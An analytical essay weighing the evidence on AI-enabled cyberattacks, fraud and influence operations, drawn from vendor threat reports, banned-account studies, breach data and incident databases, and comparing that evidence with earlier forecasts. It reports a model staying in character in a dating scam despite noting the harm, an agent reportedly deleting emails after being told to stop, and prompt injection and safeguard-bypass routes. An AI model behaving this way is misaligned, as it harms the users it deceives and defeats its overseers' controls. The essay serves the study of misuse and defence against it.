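In September 2026 Google reported an intrusion that its incident-response company, Mandiant, had investigated that spring. An attacker, probably after money, took over part of an organisation's cloud computing and used it to steal passwords and access keys from others. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker needed only an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours and stole thousands of credentials.

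Criminals have used scripts to search for exposed passwords for years, but an ordinary script takes time to write and often stops when something unexpected happens. In this case the agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and changed network addresses without anyone stepping in. The traffic also came from the victim's own cloud account, so it looked legitimate to the systems that received it.

The six hours may not cover the whole attack. The opening of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the original break-in and credits it to AI agents. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, counts the six hours from after the break-in, and Help Net Security is more naturally read the same way. If that is right, the figure measures how fast the attacker could exploit access he already had. The evidence is better than for GTG-1002 in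 one respect, because Mandiant investigated the intrusion as an incident responder and did not have to infer the result from prompts. But Mandiant belongs to Google, and neither the victim nor the chatbot has been publicly named.

Google described the case as part of "a gradual maturation of tradecraft". It had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. One Chinese espionage group had tried to build an automated attack framework with Gemini but had not succeeded when Google disabled its accounts and other assets.

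That "not yet" was out of date about two months later, so statements about what attackers have never done with AI should include a date. The exploit_agent server in Google's November report turned new software updates into attacks. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) describes it as the first case in which Google saw an AI framework find and exploit flaws without human intervention.

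### Anthropic's September 2026 intrusions

Anthropic's report of September 2026 is the largest collection of cases in which AI largely ran the intrusion. The Russian group GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic considers the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

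The operators built workflows in which Claude set up servers, sent phishing messages, watched for successful break-ins, ran commands on victims' machines and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose each target and otherwise intervened mainly to adjust the workflows. The group took mail from at least eight organisations. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach individual travellers, especially people connected with Ukraine.

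Phishing, stolen mail and malware that changes its appearance are all old, but rebuilding malware automatically once it is detected is newer. When defenders recognised a piece of malware, its owner used to have to build a replacement. If agents build the replacement at once, most of the work falls to the defender instead. Anthropic says that attackers can now do this faster than defenders can respond "at least in theory", but gives no figures for how often the rebuilt malware got through. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, which gives some outside support to the account of the intrusions but is little evidence of how much of the work Claude did.

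The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals large collections of data and threatens to leak them, were less selective. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for access keys left by developers. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The intruder also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another intrusion, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

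The attackers' most original idea may have been to steal victims' keys to AI services during break-ins and use them to attack other organisations, in one case for about three weeks. The victims paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under their names. Thieves have long stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but a stolen AI key can help them do work that would otherwise need more people.

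GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that had previously robbed hotel booking and financial platforms, targeted AI companies. It used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will process, to extract the keys held by an AI vendor's automated testing system. It then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. Its goal was to access an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says they all failed.

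Two other operations found undocumented flaws. GTG-10007 consisted of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. Around the clock, their agents examined the software of network and security products, proposed possible flaws, wrote code to test them and ran it on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in a major security product, but only in its own lab. GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist working alone, used Claude to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations and built a public search engine for finding people linked to the targeted political movement.

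CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* brought these cases to a wider audience but relied on Anthropic's account of them.

### Biology, fraud and propaganda

The five biology cases in the same report differ because Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. All involve working scientists who used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, several through resellers or disguised connections. They broke the company's rules, but it is uncertain whether they misused AI in the sense of trying to cause harm or break the law.

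Some of the work was still worrying. One grant application proposed research at a military institute that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful, and Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests for help with it. Another researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using two older, weaker models because the classifiers blocked such requests on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. Claude Opus 5 also drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also allowed most of the work in two cases on new compounds from venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

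As far as the published details show, nobody in these cases invented a new way to cause harm; they were looking for access to AI models. One reseller platform served dozens of life scientists, and its developer added a feature that sent questions Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. This fits the explanation that the record looks routine because of safeguards, since the blocked requests went to another company's model. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity from adversarial states' institutions, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the laboratories and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement of the efforts it considered dangerous.

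In the fraud case, GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio automated a familiar scam. It ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users bought coins to keep talking. The studio paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, because Claude could not do this and the calls made the apps look genuine.

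Staff in the "Date Bait" scam still wrote some of the messages. In the dating apps, the model wrote most of them, and people occasionally supplied proof that someone was real. Anthropic found no new technique for misusing a model. The instructions given to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and the apps charged users outside the conversation. In a few exchanges, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when a user had revealed a serious illness. The deception was therefore simple to carry out and hard to detect from any single conversation.

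The cases in the section on influence operations follow the same pattern as OpenAI's. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone responded. Anthropic rated it Category 2 on the Breakout Scale. Anthropic gave a Category 4 rating to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast its material daily on an existing radio station. The operators also used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to recommend which staff to dismiss. Across the nine cases, state media outlets reached the widest real audiences.

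One low-rated operation was more inventive. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. The contacts apparently did not know they were talking to an impersonator. Impersonation is an old tactic, but keeping up one man's voice across many private conversations used to take a skilled writer with plenty of time. The operators also used the messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2, but that rating measures reach and doesn't capture the danger to people who confide in an impersonator.

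Some of the influence cases have better outside support than the intrusions. A research project called All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about the radio operation and independently confirmed who was involved. A tip from OpenAI led to the discovery of a campaign in Kenya.

### Were the techniques old?

Anthropic concluded that the economics of the September 2026 intrusions had changed, but that none of them depended on an entirely novel technique. The table shows whether each of the main cases did.

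| Case | New technique? | New combination? | What AI changed | Support beyond the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 extortion | No | One system for intrusion, accounting and ransom notes | One person did a gang's work | None public |
| GTG-1002 espionage | No | Agents ran most of each intrusion | Less human labour per target | None public |
| Zero-day found by Google | New flaw, old type of attack | No | Wrote the exploit and perhaps found the flaw | Vendor fixed the flaw; AI's role is an inference |
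| Six-hour credential theft | No | Agents built and repaired the campaign from a victim's cloud | Time from plan to theft | Investigation by Google's own Mandiant |
| GTG-20006 espionage | No | Detection triggered an automatic rebuild | Speed of recovery after detection | Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi method |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | No | Attacks run on victims' AI keys | Speed and number of victims | None public |
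| GTG-50020 against AI firms | Known method, new kind of target | Stolen AI keys powered further attacks | Many targets in a few days | None public |
| GTG-10007 flaw research | New flaws, old type of attack | Continuous research by agents | Number of possible flaws found | None public |
| GTG-15001 dating apps | No | AI personas mixed with paid people | Number of conversations | None public |

On this evidence, the techniques were mostly old, while speed, labour and coordination changed. Whether a technique counts as old depends partly on how broadly it is defined. MITRE ATT&CK has an entry for exploiting flaws in internet-facing software, which covers every new flaw of that kind. At that level of description, almost no intrusion could count as novel. But an unknown flaw in WordPress is a new problem for a website's owner, because no update exists to fix it.

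Lower costs can also make new targets profitable, an effect that "the same methods, only faster" understates. Suppose that breaking into a small charity takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time and brings in $3,000. A criminal would lose money on the attack. If agents cut the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, although the technique and the reward have stayed the same. Anthropic expects attackers to turn to victims who were previously not worth the trouble. A charity that had reasonably considered itself too unimportant to attack would then need a new threat model.

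These cases also weaken the third step of the sceptical argument, that attackers search little. GTG-10007 ran a standing research programme, and GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach one model. The most systematic search in Anthropic's report came from an AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning for its own training. It sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A criminal gang may not have the same resources or patience, but the method is easy to imitate.

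These attackers mostly looked for new openings to pursue familiar goals. They wanted money, secrets, political advantage or access to better AI, and they searched for more flaws, keys and models that would comply with their requests. None of the published cases shows a group using AI to look for an entirely new kind of harm. A sceptic can still argue that defenders know the main categories of attack, but not that attackers limit themselves to openings defenders already know about.

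### Do skilled attacks still need skilled attackers?

In a heading, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It cites the activist, the scattered criminals and the Russian spies, and says that their campaigns would have needed many skilled operators "even just a year ago". The timing is doubtful because in August 2025, about a year before, Anthropic had already described one person extorting 17 organisations and concluded that a single operator could have the impact of a criminal team.

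The people in these cases also differed a good deal in skill. GTG-20006 appears to belong to one of the world's most experienced espionage services. The students in GTG-10007 were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. The activist worked alone but built custom scanning software as well as the search engine. Even the extortionist of 2025 knew enough to give Claude a list of preferred methods. In four weapons cases from the same 2026 report, the users already had expertise in the hardware that Claude helped them write software for.

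Better evidence of missing skill comes from people whose questions revealed what they didn't know. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Korean workers who had obtained remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. Some of them held well-paid engineering positions. The ShinyHunters affiliates often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. The French-speaking affiliate also exposed his own server's address and several passwords, which a careful professional would not be expected to do. This evidence does not show what the same people could have done without a model, because the investigators had no such comparison.

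An operation now seems to need fewer skilled people, and some of those who remain need less skill. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim in Anthropic's heading. People still made the important choices, including whom to attack and how to make money from stolen data. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so more AI autonomy did not always mean more harm. Access to AI may be replacing skill as the constraint for some groups. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts called the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers, which helps explain why so many of them steal keys.

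The FBI has since reached a view similar to Anthropic's, based on different attacks. On 13 November 2026 it warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, a free AI tool built for security testing, since at least August, and that it let people with minimal technical expertise attack several complex targets at once. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports this warning along with a limitation Google noticed in such tools, which work fast but leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to spot. An unskilled attacker using them may therefore match an expert at breaking in while still being easier to detect.

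## Counts of banned accounts, breaches and recorded incidents

Anthropic and Google reported the intrusions described so far because they stood out, so those cases cannot show how common such operations are. Researchers' counts of banned accounts, breaches at organisations and news reports of AI misuse are better for that, and most of what they found involves familiar methods. But each count leaves out a different part of the problem, and the most careful ones leave out a good deal of harm to ordinary people.

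### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. The study included only banned accounts with enough detail to show which techniques the user had wanted help with. This rule probably excludes some careful people, because accounts like the ScopeCreep developer's disposable ones would each have held very little.

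For each account, the researchers summarized the activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to entries in MITRE ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. The observations covered 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which run from scouting a target to damaging it. An observation means that a user sought Claude's help with a technique or had Claude carry it out, whether or not the technique worked on a victim.

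Most of the 832 accounts were used to prepare attacks. Users of 560 accounts (67%) sought help with developing malware. About 65% worked on disguising code or files, 56% on collecting data from a victim's computer and 55% on disabling or bypassing security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Attacks on cloud services and on the systems that manage a company's logins were also rare, although they are common in real intrusions.

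The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago, using that many might have suggested a mature, well-funded group. It is weaker evidence of such a group now that a chatbot can explain each technique to anyone who asks.

### A score that adds instead of multiplying

The researchers also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the threat, meaning how clear the user's intent was, how skilled the user seemed, what other intelligence suggested and whether the user tried to avoid detection. Another 35 depend on how much the model could contribute to the harm and how the user accessed it, with the most points for tools that can act automatically, such as Claude Code. The remaining 30 are for impact, which includes both the harm investigators observed and the harm they thought possible.

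Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. That works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks one of them fails. Guru and colleagues add scores instead, because they wanted to find accounts that deserve attention even when some information is missing. Suppose a user clearly means harm (30 points) and builds working malware with Claude (30 points), but nobody has found a victim (0 points). Multiplying gives zero even though the malware exists, while adding gives 60. The drawback of adding is that a high score does not mean an attack is likely to succeed.

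Users' skill only weakly predicted the rest of their score. The researchers took skill out of the total to avoid counting it twice, and its correlation with what remained was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was about as weak a predictor, at 0.27. Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues conclude that the riskiest users were those who had Claude do hands-on work inside a victim's network, whatever their own ability.

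That is plausible, and it fits the ShinyHunters affiliates who did not understand the systems they had entered. But the study may understate the importance of skill. Claude graded skill from the user's prompts and tools, and an expert who types short instructions can look much like a beginner. The sample also includes only people Anthropic had caught. If the best attackers are both more dangerous and harder to catch, skill and danger will seem less closely related in this sample than among attackers in general. The result for lateral movement is also partly built into the score, because an attacker moving through a victim's network has usually done some of the harm that counts toward the score.

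The weak correlation is therefore decent evidence that people with little skill can now do worrying things with Claude. But the score does not measure whether an attack works, so the correlation is poor evidence that skill no longer affects success.

### From 33% to 56% in a year

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to about 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues think users were moving from preparation to live operations. Searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated copying of stolen data by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

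They accept that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at noticing intrusions in progress, more of them would have entered the sample even if attackers were carrying out no more than before. The score also draws on Anthropic's classifiers, so a classifier that picks up more signs of harm could raise the score even if behaviour had not changed. Improvements in Claude may also have raised the score, since part of it depends on what the model can contribute. That would be a real increase in risk, but it would not mean that attackers had become more ambitious.

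The jump is also large compared with the changes in what users did. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and users still concentrated on the early stages of an attack. If many accounts had scores close to the line between low and medium, a rise of a few points could have moved a large share of them from low to medium. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers an earlier version of the data, with 793 accounts up to February 2026, and reports that fewer than 1% of them, or at most seven, rated high or critical. The final month added only 39 accounts to the data, so nearly all of the rise must have come from accounts that rated medium instead of low.

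Later counts will be hard to compare with this one because Anthropic has since extended its detection to the techniques associated with high scores. It should now find more high-risk accounts even if their number has not grown.

A count of techniques can miss what makes an account high-risk. The espionage group GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because its agent chained the stages of an attack together and chose the next step without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no entry for that behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such entries.

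### Breaches at organisations

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, collects data on the victims' side of attacks. Almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers, send it anonymised records, and its analysts add publicly disclosed cases. Its 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, meaning events that compromised the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. More than 22,000 of these were confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorised party obtained data. That is more breaches than in any earlier report, but Verizon also recruited more contributors and gathered more data in bulk from extortion campaigns, so the total is a poor measure of whether attacks are increasing.

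A victim may be unable to tell whether the attacker used a chatbot, so for its analysis of AI, Verizon worked with Anthropic on the 793 accounts. Verizon's analysts wanted to know whether attackers were using Claude for common or unusual techniques. They measured a technique's rarity using MITRE's published list of known malicious programs and hacking tools, which shows the techniques each one uses. If dozens of these programs use a technique, an attacker who asks Claude for help with it is doing what many others have done.

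For the median observation, Verizon found 55 known programs that used the same technique. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program. Common techniques included disguising files and removing the traces of an intrusion. One rare technique was hiding malware in the firmware that runs before a computer's operating system loads.

These figures are the best numerical support for the first step of the sceptical argument, that recorded misuse is mostly routine. Verizon points out that "rare" here means rare within MITRE's catalogue, so a technique missing from the catalogue could not appear in the count. The figures also do not support the fourth step, that unplanned-for harm is a small part of the risk. If 98 of every 100 attacks were routine and cost the victim $10,000 each, while two used an unfamiliar technique and cost $1 million each, the routine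 attacks would do $980,000 of damage and the other two would do $2 million. These numbers are invented, and routine attacks could just as easily do more of the damage in reality, but a count of techniques cannot show which is the case.

Verizon also compared what Anthropic's users asked for with how real breaches began. In Anthropic's data, phishing made up 44% of the observations about getting into a network, ahead of exploiting software flaws at 32%. But phishing began only 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests, cautiously, that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. The evidence is thin, because phishing's share of breaches doesn't measure how often phishing succeeds. The share would stay at 16% if successful attacks of every kind doubled. The two sets of data also overlap by only eight months.

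Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common way in. AI may have helped, since Anthropic's users were asking for this kind of work. But organisations were also falling behind on repairs, so attackers would have found more unrepaired systems even without AI. The median organisation had 16 flaws to fix from the American government's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited, up from 11 the year before. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of such flaws, down from 38%.

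Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. It added that this conclusion might be out of date by publication. Both datasets end before May 2026, when Google reported the zero-day exploit it attributed to AI.

### Counting the news

Other researchers count incidents that journalists have reported. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, was an early attempt. The AI Incident Database, which gives each event an ID number, is still growing. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts its latest additions by theme. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers news automatically.

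| Collection | Size | Who finds the cases | What counts as one case | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | 191 cases, January 2023 to March 2024 | Researchers, using a tool that scans news and social media, and their own searches | One reported misuse or demonstration, after removal of duplicates | Covert operations, methods that are new or hard to detect, minor harm |
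| AI Incident Database, as described by Atherton | 148 new IDs, May to July 2026 | Editors and people who submit reports | One event or campaign of any size | Cases in places or languages that nobody has searched |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 entries | Software that scans news | One event, covered by one or more articles | Anything the news does not report |

Marchal and colleagues found that most cases required little technical skill. People used widely available tools, mainly to imitate real people or fabricate evidence, and usually wanted to influence opinion, defraud someone or make money. The researchers also listed eight ways of attacking AI systems themselves, such as getting past a model's restrictions or extracting its parameters. Most examples of these attacks came from security researchers demonstrating a weakness, so the more technical cases are poor evidence of what criminals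 were doing.

Sceptics can cite this study as early evidence that misuse is simple, and for 2023 it probably was. But news reports are a poor way to find skilled misuse, because a spy who uses a chatbot to write malware tries to hide it, while a fake picture of a politician is meant to be seen. The researchers partly acknowledged this problem when they warned that covert and novel operations might be missing.

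The AI Incident Database shows how much a count can depend on who does the counting. Atherton logged 101 incident IDs for August to October 2025, 108 for the next three months, and 148 for May to July 2026. He warns against reading this rise of nearly half within a year as growth in incidents, because many entries concern older events. After reports of faked media around Kosovo's election, for example, he searched the local press and worked backwards. That search is the main reason 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence concern Kosovo.

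Many of the 148 entries are not misuse. They include robotaxis that drove into floodwater and lawyers who cited court cases a chatbot had invented. The groups for scams, political influence and sexual imagery, where misuse is most common, contain 64 entries. Even some of those are errors, such as when Grok reportedly called a real video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake.

Cases also vary widely in size. One ID covers a phone call in which someone used a cloned voice, apparently that of a man's daughter, to extort $13,000. Another covers a network of investment scams across 15,500 web domains. Counting each as one case is reasonable in a catalogue, but it makes percentages hard to interpret.

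A few entries bear more directly on whether attackers look for new methods. Somebody reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. In Brazil, somebody hid instructions in a labour-court petition, reportedly to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. Neither trick required much technical skill, but both were attempts to find a weakness that the designers had overlooked. Both are among the roundup's 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity, which also include a case in which an AI agent reportedly tried to delete its user's emails after she had told it to stop.

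Cybernews, a security news site, has classified the database's 346 incidents from 2025. TechRound reports that 179 of them involved fake audio, images or video. Fraud appeared in 132, and 107 of those frauds used deepfakes. Someone who read only this analysis would think that the typical misuser of AI fakes a voice or a face, rather than writing malware as Anthropic's analysis would suggest. Anthropic studied accounts banned for cyber misuse, where we would expect few deepfakes. Journalists can see a deepfake of a celebrity, but they can rarely tell from a data theft that AI was involved.

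The OECD's monitor has more than ten times as many entries as the database. It covers AI in general and includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. One entry, for example, is about a Dutch data company that sued OpenAI over the use of its product database for training. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) grouped the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracked each theme's share of coverage over time. These shares measure media attention, so the share for cyberattacks can fall when newspapers write more about chatbots and children, even if criminals attack as often as before.

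Some researchers are trying to correct for this. TIME reports that one of them, Mylius, is working with the AI Incident Database and others on methods borrowed from disease surveillance, where the number of known infections similarly depends on how many people take a test. Mylius also found that trends differ by type of harm, which a single total for "AI incidents" would not show. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's conversations with chatbots rose.

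### Simple misuse that does great harm

Deepfake fraud is the most common subject in the database's latest batch, with 27 entries for scams and impersonation. This kind of fraud takes little skill. A criminal makes a video in which a famous person recommends an investment, pays to advertise it on social media and waits for responses. According to Atherton, a self-employed father in Somerset reportedly lost £140,000 after seeing a fake video of Martin Lewis, a British consumer champion. A pensioner in Ontario reportedly lost nearly $1 million to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. Other scammers seek smaller sums, such as those in Florida who sent families AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs and asked for money to pay the vet.

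Larger criminal businesses use similar methods. One entry in the database covers 007TG, a platform reportedly used by scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds, though nobody has established how much of that money AI helped bring in. Another entry describes a trafficked worker in Myanmar who was reportedly forced to run scams on a platform with AI features. Figures for money lost don't count victims like him.

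These cases are easy to list but very hard to total. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor, although the claim in its title concerns tens of millions of people. AI generated the summary, and the OECD says the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, so the figure is not an official statistic. The figure also covers everyone the calls targeted, a much larger group than those who paid. An official estimate of losses would have to come from police complaints, bank records or a proper survey, because adding up news stories counts the dramatic cases and misses people too embarrassed to tell anyone.

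Verizon's report does not fill the gap, because it covers organisations and leaves out fraud against individuals. Its analysts say that AI may have made such fraud more successful, but that they cannot measure this. Their finding that phishing accounts for the same share of breaches as before therefore does not show whether individuals, such as pensioners targeted by phone, are at greater risk.

Sexual imagery is harder still to count, and money is a poor measure of the harm. Twelve of the 148 entries involve it. Students in Texas, Illinois and Tasmania reportedly made or shared fake nude pictures of their classmates, and a man in Egypt reportedly used fabricated sexual content to blackmail a relative. One entry covers a single image that a pupil posted on Snapchat, while another covers hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography that prosecutors accuse a New Jersey man of publishing. The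 number of entries therefore gives almost no idea of the number of victims, many of whom may never report what happened or even know that the images exist.

The people who made these images needed little technical skill and did not have to break into anything or write any code. In one case, users of X asked Grok to undo the redactions in photographs of women and children from the Jeffrey Epstein files, and Grok reportedly generated images in response.

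## Whether recorded misuse had been foreseen

The second step of the sceptical argument is that defenders had already planned for the kinds of misuse on record. Counts of accounts and incidents don't settle this, because a technique can be common without anybody having predicted its use with AI. Testing the claim requires forecasts made before the cases occurred. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is an unusually broad one, published in February 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. It built on a workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It covered AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and listed 19 malicious uses, from automated phishing to swarms of robots.

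Parts of the list closely resemble much later threat reports. Brundage and colleagues expected software to write phishing messages from what victims had posted online, and thought attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. They expected chatbots to win people's trust in long conversations, as the personas in GTG-15001's dating apps did. They also pointed out that anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, which checks it with dozens of security products, so an attacker could have AI produce many versions of a malicious program and learn which ones went undetected. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 used agents in much the same way. The list also included using past software flaws to find new ones, which some actors in Google's May 2026 report were trying to do.

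They also argued that if AI made attacks cheaper, it could become worthwhile to attack people and organisations that had not been worth the effort before. Anthropic reached the same conclusion from its own cases eight years later.

Other scenarios have no counterpart in the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cases described so far. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. In another, criminals use neural networks to keep finding new flaws for ransomware called WannaLaugh to exploit, and it infects hundreds of millions of devices and demands €300 from each victim. A chatbot company would be badly placed to notice a robot bomb, so the lack of one in these reports is weak evidence that none has occurred. The timing was also off, since the five-year horizon ended in February 2023, before OpenAI had begun publishing its cases. But Brundage and colleagues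 did not offer the scenarios as firm predictions, and they wrote that people would "undoubtedly" invent malicious uses they had not foreseen.

### Forecasts specific enough to fail

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the results of asking outside experts to misuse the model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. It could write realistic phishing emails if given background on the target, but it was poor at finding targets. It could explain flaws in short pieces of code, but performed badly when the experts asked it to build exploits for them.

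OpenAI's early cases fit these results well, since most involved comments, translation and debugging. But the experts had measured what one model could do in 2023, not predicted what attackers would do with its successors. As a forecast, the result on exploits would have been wrong by May 2026, when Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed a model had helped find and write.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made firmer predictions in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024. It estimated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack over the next two years. It expected novices to gain most in phishing and similar deception, from a low base, and nothing in lateral movement (spreading through a network after breaking in). The NCSC thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and would mostly be open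 to groups with money, expertise and good data.

The first part of the forecast held up fairly well. In August 2025, Anthropic published its first case of an AI system running much of an extortion campaign, and only 6.5% of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude for lateral movement. That percentage is weak support because it measures what people asked for, while the forecast was about how much AI would help them.

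In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which was already down to days. The exploit_agent framework that Google found in 2026 cut that time to hours in at least one case. NCSC also thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. No person took part in the exploit_agent case, which counts against this forecast, although attacking a flaw that an update has already revealed is arguably not very advanced. "Unlikely" is also a term from the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, so a single exception would not refute the forecast.

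The agency was less accurate about who would benefit. It expected AI help with zero-days to benefit mainly skilled groups, those that could adapt models through further training or build their own. The activist behind the 2026 WordPress exploit worked alone and used Claude. The forecast covered this type of attack but did not anticipate that a lone activist would carry it out. A small political organisation that relied on the forecast could reasonably have concluded that AI-assisted zero-days were a problem for governments and large companies.

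### Malware, stolen access and copied models

Three kinds of misuse that directly involve AI services match the forecasts less closely. One is malware that queries a model while running. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI could steer malware where people could not. Their example was Stuxnet, which disrupted Iran's nuclear programme but could not receive commands once it reached computers cut off from the internet. By contrast, the malware that eventually appeared needs a connection to a model running elsewhere.

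The earliest known example may be MalTerminal, a Windows program that had OpenAI's GPT-4 write ransomware or code for controlling a victim's computer remotely. According to The Hacker News (2025), researchers at the security firm SentinelOne dated it to before November 2023 because it contacted a web address that OpenAI phased out that month. They found no sign that anyone had used it on a victim, and it may have been a demonstration or a testing tool. Attackers were using another program, PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG, by 2025. According to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had sent it as an attachment to phishing messages. The program generated pictures for the victim while separately running its malicious instructions.

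Criminals also steal access to AI that other people pay for. The security firm Sysdig described one such attack in May 2024 and named it LLMjacking. The attackers took cloud credentials from a system with an old, unpatched flaw and used them to target ten AI services. They meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid the bill. Sysdig noted that earlier discussion of attacks on language models had mostly concerned harmful prompts and tampering with training data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New 'LLMjacking' Attack Exploits Stolen Cloud Credentials* quoted a comment that attackers were finding "more ways to exploit AI models than we initially expected".

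A company can also misuse a rival's model by distillation, which means training its own model on the rival's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user might also reach, so an investigator checking accounts one at a time could easily miss the campaign.

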